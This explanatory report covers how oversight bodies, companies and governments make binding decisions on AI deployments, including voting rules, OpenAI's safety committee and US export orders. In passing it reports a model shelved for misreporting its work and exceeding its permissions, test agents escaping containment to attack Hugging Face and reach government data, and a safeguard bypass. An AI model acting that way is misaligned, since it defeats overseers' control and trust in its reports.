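# How AI Oversight Bodies with Many Reviewers Make Binding Decisions on Deployments

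## What is a binding decision on an AI deployment?

A *deployment* puts an AI system into use, whether inside the company that developed it, for selected customers or for the public. The developer usually decides alone when a system is fit for use and who may use it, but some deployments also need the agreement of others, such as a committee of directors, a board of outside experts or a government department. A *reviewer* is a person, organisation or AI system that judges whether a deployment should go ahead. An *oversight body* is a group of reviewers with a defined remit over deployments and a procedure for deciding. A *binding decision* is a decision by an oversight body that a law, a contract or a corporate rule obliges the developer to follow.

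Reviewers disagree, so an oversight body needs a procedure for turning several judgements into one decision. Different procedures can produce different decisions from the same judgements. In an invented example, a developer called Larkfield has trained a new model and asks five reviewers to approve it. Amara tests software security, Boris studies biological weapons, Chen is a lawyer, Dalia audits AI companies, and Emil used to work for a regulator.

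### More than yes or no

The five could approve the model, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, for example that Larkfield screens requests about pathogens. They could choose staged access, in which Larkfield gives the model to a small group first and then to more people in steps. They could delay their decision until Larkfield has run a missing test. If problems appear after release, they could order Larkfield to withdraw the model.

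Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went through most of these within a month in 2026, partly by choice and partly under orders. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public with heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. It then trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted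 the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

The same underlying model had two sets of safeguards and two groups of users, so it helps to think of reviewers as ruling on a deployment rather than a model. Withdrawal worked here only because Anthropic controlled access. If it had published the model for anyone to download, an order to withdraw it would not have recovered the copies.

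### Why internal use counts

Larkfield's engineers may have been using the model for months by the time the five reviewers meet. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before its public release. If the reviewers' authority starts at public release, they are ruling on a system that is already in use.

That work can be riskier than anything a customer does. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, meaning models that comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read and change private code and start training runs. Companies use such models for AI research, so internal deployment shapes the models the public gets later.

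Calling all this deployment makes it unclear when Larkfield should call the reviewers in, because internal systems change continuously and have no launch date. A vote before every experiment would stop research, but Larkfield could set a trigger, such as the first time the model gets permission to change working code. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research and development, and Pistillo considers it an open question how far the Act covers internal use at all. But according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), "deploy" can in most cases be read more broadly than public or commercial release.

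Reviewers also have to know that the internal use exists. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that outside oversight of internal use is limited. They propose that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safety measures apply and who governs them. A binding decision can cover use inside a company when someone has the power to make one. The June order, for example, covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

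### What makes a decision binding

Suppose the five refuse and Larkfield's chief executive releases the model anyway. If the reviewers have no remedy, their vote was an *advisory opinion*, a finding that the developer or a regulator may set aside.

Reviewers who can only advise a company can still hurt it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) reports that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, publicly resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Reviewers can also publish their findings and leave it to employees, shareholders and the press to pressure the company.

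A company can at any time reverse its own decision to withhold a model, so that decision is not binding. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. OpenAI presented this as its own choice.

Binding force has three sources, and they differ most in what happens to a developer that ignores the decision.

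- **Law.** If a statute gives the reviewers their power, Larkfield breaks the law by releasing the model. Depending on the statute, the state can fine the company, ask a court for an order or prosecute. The June order had this kind of force, and Anthropic complied while disputing the grounds.
- **Contract.** Larkfield can sign an agreement to follow the reviewers' decisions. If it breaks the agreement they can sue, but *How to design an AI ethics board* warns that they cannot force the company to comply and that the worst legal consequence is liability under the contract. (Courts do sometimes order a party to perform, though damages are the ordinary remedy.) A contract therefore binds about as tightly as the penalty in it. A developer that expects a billion dollars from a launch will not lose sleep over a ten-million-dollar penalty.
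- **Corporate rule.** Larkfield's charter, its bylaws or the rights attached to its shares can make the reviewers' approval a condition of release. An executive who goes ahead without it exceeds their authority. If the rule lets the reviewers remove directors, they can replace the people who ignored them, and a party with legal standing can ask a court to enforce the charter. A policy that management wrote, and can rewrite, gives them much less.

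Authority can also come from several of these sources at once. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, gets its authority to halt a release from a board resolution, a contract and an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025).

A decision can be binding even if it can be overridden. *How to design an AI ethics board* gives the example of a contract that lets the company's directors override the ethics board with the same majority. If four of Larkfield's five reviewers vote against release, the directors would need four-fifths of their own votes to release the model. The decision still binds the chief executive, and it binds the directors until enough of them vote to override it.

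### One body that votes, or a chain of bodies

So far the five reviewers have voted as a single body. Larkfield might instead need approval from three separate bodies in turn: its internal safety team, the five-member board, and a government agency. Each stage at which somebody can stop the proposal is a *veto point*, so this chain has three, including the board's vote.

Formally, a chain looks like a single body that has to be unanimous, since one refusal blocks approval in either. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) describes voting rules as "k of n", meaning that a proposal passes if at least k of the n reviewers approve it. Unanimity among five reviewers is five of five, and the paper's formula for a hierarchy, in which every level has to approve, is the same as for unanimity.

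The formula leaves out time and bargaining. In a chain, the agency may see the model six weeks after the safety team did, with new test results and perhaps after Larkfield has changed it. If the safety team refuses, the agency may never review the model at all. Around a table, Amara can drop her objection in return for a condition that the other four accept in the same meeting. Larkfield would have to take the same amendment back to everyone in a chain who had approved the earlier proposal.

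### Voting rules, quorums and deadlock

The *voting rule* is the number or share of reviewers whose agreement a decision needs. Say Amara, Boris and Chen want to release the model, while Dalia and Emil want to refuse it. In the table below, their opinions stay the same and only Larkfield's charter changes.

| Rule in Larkfield's charter | Result when three favour release and two oppose it |
|---|---|
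| A majority decides | Release |
| Release needs all five | No release |
| A majority decides, but Emil can refuse alone | No release |
| Any decision needs four votes; without one, the model stays unreleased | No release |
| Any decision needs four votes; without one, Larkfield may release after 30 days | Release |

If any decision needs four votes, a three-to-two vote is a *deadlock*, because neither release nor refusal has enough votes. The *default outcome*, which is what happens to the deployment if the body reaches no decision, then applies. A developer that gets to write the default may care less about who sits on the body.

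A body with an odd number of reviewers can still deadlock, even under simple majority, because reviewers have more than two options. If Amara and Boris want full release, Chen and Dalia want staged access, and Emil wants a delay, no option has the three votes needed for a majority. A plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins, would also fail here because full release and staged access tie.

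A *veto* is the power of one reviewer or body to stop a proposal alone. The charter can give one to Emil by name, and a unanimity rule gives one to every reviewer, even if the rule doesn't use the word. Some writers use the term more loosely. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) includes a sample charter for a university committee in which a "veto" takes five of eight votes. The committee can therefore veto research, but no member can do so alone, and a four-to-four tie does not block the research.

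A *quorum* is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. *How to design an AI ethics board* notes that a decision made without a quorum may be void. A majority can mean a majority of all members or only of those present. If Larkfield's board has a quorum of three and requires only a majority of those present, two members can bind the company. If the quorum is four, Dalia and Emil can prevent any decision by not attending.

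The same work warns that setting the quorum or required majority too high could bias a board towards inaction. When an AI system will be released unless the board blocks it, inaction allows the deployment to go ahead.

### Mistakes in both directions

If the reviewers approve Larkfield's model when it would help an amateur break into a hospital's network, they have made a *false approval*, which means allowing a deployment they should have stopped. If they stop the model when it is safe enough to deploy, they have made a *false block*.

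The voting rule trades these errors against each other. Li and Hai, who build on work by the economists Sah and Stiglitz, explain that unanimity reduces false approvals but rejects more good proposals, and that permissive rules do the reverse. The best rule for a given board becomes stricter as false approvals become more harmful relative to false blocks, but how strict it should be also depends on how often reviewers err individually and together. A board of five careful people can therefore still have a bad voting rule. If a false approval could kill people and a false block would lose Larkfield a month's sales, a bare majority may well be too lenient.

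False blocks are harder to recognise afterwards than harmful releases, which leave victims, because withholding a harmless model leaves nothing to inspect. Anthropic's account of June amounts to a claim that the order was a false block. It found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding and ran the tests itself. It also built a better filter during the suspension, so the time was not entirely wasted even if the order was a mistake.

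### What independence requires

A vote by five reviewers means little if Larkfield can arrange the result beforehand. The reviewers' independence depends on who appoints them, who can remove them, who pays them and what evidence they can see.

Larkfield could pick the first five members itself or leave that to a separate formation committee. Who fills later vacancies matters as much, because a company that fills each one can change the board's direction without ever overruling it. *How to design an AI ethics board* therefore favours letting the board choose its own new members, although the board is then not accountable to anyone outside it for those choices.

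Removing a reviewer should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. How a reviewer voted on a deployment should never be a reason. If Larkfield can dismiss Dalia the week after she votes no, the other four reviewers will see that voting no could get them dismissed too. A purely internal board is weaker still, because management or the directors can disband it at will.

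Money can also influence reviewers, though less visibly. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, is funded through a trust so that Meta does not pay the members directly, although Meta appoints the trustees. For outside auditors like Dalia, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

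Access to evidence is hard to combine with the rest. Larkfield's employees would find it easier than outsiders to learn what is happening there but harder to say no, while outsiders may know only what Larkfield chooses to tell them. Brundage and colleagues try to combine access with independence by giving independent auditors deep access to non-public material, including the model's internals, the training process, governance records and interviews with staff. They suggest that only part of the audit team see certain information, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Where material is too sensitive to share directly, an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the auditors.

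## Who inside or beside an AI company can stop a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, can stop the company from releasing a model. At first it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Within months the board turned it into an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left it. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns, but it would exercise that oversight "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could act alone.

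### The agreements with California and Delaware

Two agreements in October 2025 gave the committee itself the power to stop a release. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. That year, OpenAI wanted to turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, which has to pursue a stated mission as well as make money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, each agreed not to object in return for commitments.

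Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit gives it an "effective approval right" over what the for-profit does on safety and security. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit's. He can attend all of the for-profit's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, but he cannot vote.

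The committee can also halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so it can refuse a model that passes every test if its members think the tests missed something. Without that power, it would only check whether models met the thresholds, and whoever wrote the thresholds would in effect make the decision.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments. Both states also required the for-profit's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not what stockholders stand to gain or lose, when they decide on safety and security. So a director may not vote for a risky release because the company needs the revenue. The rule is hard to enforce, since a director who does this can always give a different reason.

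The California memorandum describes the committee's power both as a right to approve releases and as a power to halt them. The difference could matter a lot if the members are evenly split, because a tie would block a release that needs the committee's approval but allow one that goes ahead unless the committee orders a halt. The contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit may settle which applies, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, was still asking OpenAI to disclose the contract's wording in September 2026. The coalition also points out that OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders do not know which decisions the approval right covers.

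### Members, votes and who can overrule them

In 2024 the committee's members were Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Fortune (2025) still counted four members in November 2025. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center. If nobody has left, the committee has five members.

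The OpenAI committee's voting rule appears to be unpublished. Neither state's published terms include one, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Where a company's own documents don't set a rule, Delaware corporation law makes a majority of a committee's members a quorum and lets a majority of those present act for the committee. If that default applies, two of the five members could make a decision at a meeting of three.

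Most of the committee's members (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) also help run the company whose releases they review, and only the mission-only rule separates the two roles. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all the nonprofit's directors at the time of the restructuring except Kolter would also serve on the for-profit's board, partly "to avoid fragmented governance", although dividing governance is roughly the purpose of an independent committee.

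The states wanted at least one director besides Kolter to be serving only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Christiano, who will be a non-voting observer on the for-profit's board, seems to meet Delaware's condition, which counts directors who do not sit on both boards. California's version requires "at least one current" nonprofit director, and he was not a director when OpenAI signed it, though the Attorney General may well accept him anyway. Christiano also advises the US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

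The nonprofit's board can probably overrule the committee, since it created the committee's powers by resolution and could presumably amend them. It would have to notify California's Attorney General before any material change but would not need his consent. The for-profit's directors are in a weaker position because the nonprofit appoints them all and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain notes that the nonprofit's right to fire them is not exclusive, but nobody else can appoint their successors.

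### How the committee has used its power

Kolter told an interviewer in 2025 that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. According to Not For Private Gain, he later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

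This is good evidence that the committee does something, but weaker evidence that its decisions bind the company, because management accepted them each time. It would be a better test if the committee refused a launch that Altman badly wanted, but Kolter's testimony does not describe such a case.

The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, but its record on development is harder to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing internally had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain's account of the preceding weeks includes several moments when someone could have stopped the tests. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI patched it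 and resumed cyber evaluations. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about any of this. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

All the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the for-profit. The California memorandum requires the for-profit to supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so the board can get the committee more staff if it needs them.

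In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. So far, outsiders can verify very little of what the committee does.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

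In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision. According to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It was also worse at staying within its permissions. It continued with tasks without asking the user first, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might have been unsafe.

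The new model was better in other ways, as it could complete more demanding work without help and was less "lazy". Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when it meets an obstacle. Two reviewers could look at the same test results and disagree about how much deception to accept in return for more diligence, so the assessment was a judgement even though it was based on tests.

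It is unclear who made that judgement. Neither CBS News nor *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) mentions the committee, and Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". Earlier that month, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reported, citing TechCrunch, that the committee had the final say on releases such as Astra. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, which decides under the company's Preparedness Framework whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The committee may have refused the model, endorsed a refusal by staff or never voted on it, and its confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell which.

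If management shelved the model, it can reverse that decision itself, but if the committee refused it, OpenAI would presumably have to go back to the committee. Jackson reports that OpenAI will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so someone will have to decide whether to release a closely related model.

The decision also concerned release to users, and Jain's explanation suggests that OpenAI sets a lower bar for internal use. She said development should be safe in both cases, but "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar".

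### Should a company make this decision alone?

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. His main argument is about money. The best model on the market is worth a great deal, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, which made it even more costly. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving well, its competitors may take the chance to rush out their own models. Jackson also distrusts OpenAI because it has repeatedly failed to contain its models and, by his account, took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

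RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) gives the opposite reading, that internal review worked as intended. OpenAI tested the model, the model failed, and the company gave up the product rather than release something its own safety team would not clear. RedState adds that Washington can write rules for American companies but not for Chinese ones, so slowing American developers has a drawback. It concedes that there are "obvious questions" about companies that judge wrongly or have lower standards.

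The two disagree about what the next company would do, or the same company in a worse year, and hardly at all about Astra itself. One good decision is little evidence about those other cases. The public hears when a company announces that it is holding back a model, but may never hear that management released one despite reviewers' doubts, so a record of publicised refusals will make internal review look better than it is.

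(Some people will suspect that OpenAI shelved the model to make it sound powerful. Jackson expects this too, but he notes that investors have been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which would make it an odd sales technique.)

Still, Jackson's argument applies most strongly to a decision that management makes and can reverse. OpenAI already has a committee meant to make that decision instead of management. If the committee had announced the refusal and given its reasons, RedState's case would be stronger. Jackson would probably still want a government to decide, since the committee's members are OpenAI directors.

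### Anthropic's executives and its trust

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with power over the board, but they didn't need approval from either. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so it may approve models differently today.

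The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, with the number rising in stages to a majority of the board. (Christiano was one of the first trustees.) To stop a release, the trustees would need directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive, and the model could be out long before that happened. The trust could still affect releases indirectly, because a chief executive who knows that the trustees choose most of the board has a reason to listen to them.

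A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic disclosed this when it announced the trust in 2023, but did not say then how large the supermajority must be. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a few large investors could take away the trust's powers or whether nearly every stockholder would have to agree.

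### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, so a model can reach the public through either company. The two companies therefore set up a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both, to review new models before release.

In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had and that the board had not approved them beforehand.

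A body like this depends on the partners bringing it their plans. Microsoft already had the model and a search engine to put it in, and nothing technical stopped it from connecting the two. In section 1's example, Larkfield would have the same problem if it gave a partner a copy of its model and only afterwards asked the five reviewers to vote. A joint board could prevent this by releasing the model to the partner only after approval.

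It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still reviews releases. The California memorandum covers OpenAI's approval rights in some detail but gives the board no role.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Both companies have published rules that leave the decision with internal bodies. The early 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies to models that reach certain dangerous levels of capability. Google may make such a model generally available only after an internal governance body finds that its "safety case", a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, is adequate. The framework names several councils that could do this, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, but does not set out how they vote.

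Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from early 2025, gives the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Meta commits not to release a model if the risk remains high after safeguards, but Meta's own people assess that risk, so the strictness of the commitment depends on how strictly they assess it. Either company may have changed its procedure since.

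### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, divides the design of an ethics board into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. The table compares the bodies on membership and decision-making, where their rules differ most. The Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta rows describe the older documents discussed above.

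| Body | Number of reviewers | Voting rule | Binding on the release? | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Five, if nobody has left | Apparently unpublished | Yes, by board resolution and contract | Probably the nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two | Joint decision | Yes, on staff | The board of directors |
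| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five at its founding | Unclear | No, it elects directors | A supermajority of stockholders can change its powers |
| Deployment Safety Board | Unclear | Unclear | Supposedly, but Microsoft bypassed it in 2022 | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Not in the framework | Not in the framework | Yes, as company policy | Google's management and directors |
| Meta's leadership team | Not in the framework | Not in the framework | Yes, as company policy | Meta's chief executive and directors |

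Schuett and his co-authors distinguish external boards from internal ones, and they expected few companies to accept an external board with real power. In 2023 the only ethics board they found that could make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts rather than models. OpenAI's committee, which they did not discuss, is a hybrid. It is internal to the nonprofit but external to the for-profit, and a contract connects it to the company it restrains. This gives it better access to information than an external board and more legal power than an ordinary internal one, although the overlap between the nonprofit's and the for-profit's boards weakens the separation.

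The committee is also small, with five members, while the ethics boards that Schuett et al. counted had between 7 and 22. Small groups agree more easily, but one member's conflict of interest has more effect. They are also less likely to include an expert on every danger a new model might pose, and the committee needs to judge risks in biology and cybersecurity as well as alignment. The choice of members can also decide whether a board survives. In 2019, Google closed an outside AI council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members.

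*How to design an AI ethics board* treats the time members can give as part of the same choice. It suggests that more time is crucial when cases are complex and the stakes are high, as when assessing a model before release. A part-time board may also be unable to review a company's risk management properly, because that takes a lot of time and a good understanding of how the company works. Full-time members would gain that understanding more easily, but they are expensive, and qualified people are likely to have other commitments. This problem is hard for OpenAI's committee because the models change quickly and its members have other careers.

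Reviewers also need information, and a company can control what they know without lying to them, by sending a report late or hiding the important finding in a long document. Under OpenAI's 2024 arrangement, company leaders briefed the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee also received reports on technical assessments and had some contact with safety staff. Schuett and his co-authors suggest that a board also build relationships with a few employees it trusts and check the company's account against other sources, such as internal auditors. If OpenAI's committee had done this, it might have heard about the escaping agents in June from the staff who were watching them.

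The rules for calling a meeting matter for the same reason. A board that can meet only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency that the company has not noticed or does not want to discuss. The attack on Hugging Face took a weekend, and OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its own models were responsible.

Adding a board can also make the earlier checks worse. If engineers believe the reviewers above them will catch any serious problem, they may test less thoroughly, and the reviewers may assume the engineers have already looked. Schuett and his co-authors therefore want companies to be clear about what the board does and does not check. That is difficult when a committee's proceedings are confidential, unless the committee at least explains its checks to the engineers whose models it reviews.

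## What power do governments and outside auditors have over a release?

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task), but both can take a model off the market afterwards. The European Commission has explicit power to do this under the AI Act but does not appear to have used it. The US Commerce Department has no such explicit power, but in June 2026 it achieved much the same result through export law. Outside auditors have less power because, although they can usually tell a company that its model is dangerous, the company decides whether to release it.

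### From an alert to a withdrawal order in the European Union

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from section 1, offers its model in Europe, and some scientists suspect that the model helps people attack power grids. Under the AI Act, the Commission appoints a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can send a "qualified alert", a warning with reasons, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. To send one, the panel must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union, or that it belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" class, whose developers have extra duties.

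An implementing regulation of March 2025 governs how the panel issues alerts. An alert can only start an assessment, no matter how many experts support it. The Act allows the Commission to respond but does not require it to.

If the Commission takes up the case, the AI Office informs the AI Board, which has one representative from each of the 27 member states. The office can ask Larkfield for documents. If the documents don't settle the matter, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, after consulting the Board. The Board has no veto at any stage, so a national government that wants Larkfield's model taken off the market or kept on it has to persuade the Commission.

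The AI Office may then negotiate with Larkfield, and the Commission can make legally binding any safety commitments Larkfield offers. Otherwise, the Commission can require Larkfield to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but it is effectively binding because a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €10 billion, Larkfield could be fined up to €300 million.

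The Commission has 27 members and decides by a majority of its members, although it can delegate decisions. The experts and the member states only advise it. It can open a case even if the panel has not issued an alert.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have ordered any developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model by December. In Europe, a model stays on the market if nobody acts, whereas in the chain of approvals in section 1, a body that did nothing held up the release.

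### Thirty days of voluntary access in the United States

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI review on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as not wanting to "get in the way of that lead". The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days.

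*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) is the full text of that version, Executive Order 14409. It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The review therefore comes before the first outside customers get the model, and well before its public release.

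All of this is voluntary. Under the order, the review provisions may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer can decline review and release its model anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the criteria are narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the problem. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking would fall outside the tests the order describes.

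The government has kept the framework secret, so it is hard to say more about how the review works. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

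Parts of the review framework have leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that the review exempts open-source models and limits how developers' own staff can use a new model during the 30 days. If that is right, the review covers internal deployment as well as release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left and right wants the framework published, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Secrecy gives big companies that know the rules an advantage in planning launches over smaller competitors, which have to guess.

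De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review powerful models but argues that developers need to know when the review period starts, who can extend it and what happens when it ends. She would let the release proceed at that point unless officials cite a legal power to stop it and give their reasons. She also wants a fixed list of possible results, from "proceed" to a restriction, each with a written rationale. Her default would prevent officials from blocking a release by not acting, but it would also allow a release before short-staffed testers had finished their work.

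She thinks the government could publish the thresholds and keep the tests classified. It has long done this with encryption, where export rules gave companies a bit length to check against. By her account, the administration has instead told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments.

In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Its stated job is to coordinate federal work on keeping America ahead. Trump does not seem to have given it authority to approve or refuse a release.

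### How one letter took two models offline

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic. It did so in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Bloomberg obtained and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the deadline at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, as Section 1 described.

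This was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to China.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the rules did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, when a company applies for an export licence, the departments of State, Defense and Energy also review the application. The department could therefore stop Anthropic on its own, although getting permission would ordinarily have involved four departments.

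Different parts of the government may not have agreed about the model. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Kessler said that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that CAISI makes such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is not a neutral source, and good safeguards can still leave a risk that a minister finds unacceptable. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the testers recommended the order, opposed it or never gave a view.

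#### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce Department regulation lets it require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both a poor fit. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered nearly every foreigner. Users also receive only answers to their prompts, while the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on the company's servers. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a technique called distillation. But distillation looks similar to reconstructing source code from a compiled program. A skilled engineer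 can sometimes do that, yet export rules do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreign national in the US as an export.

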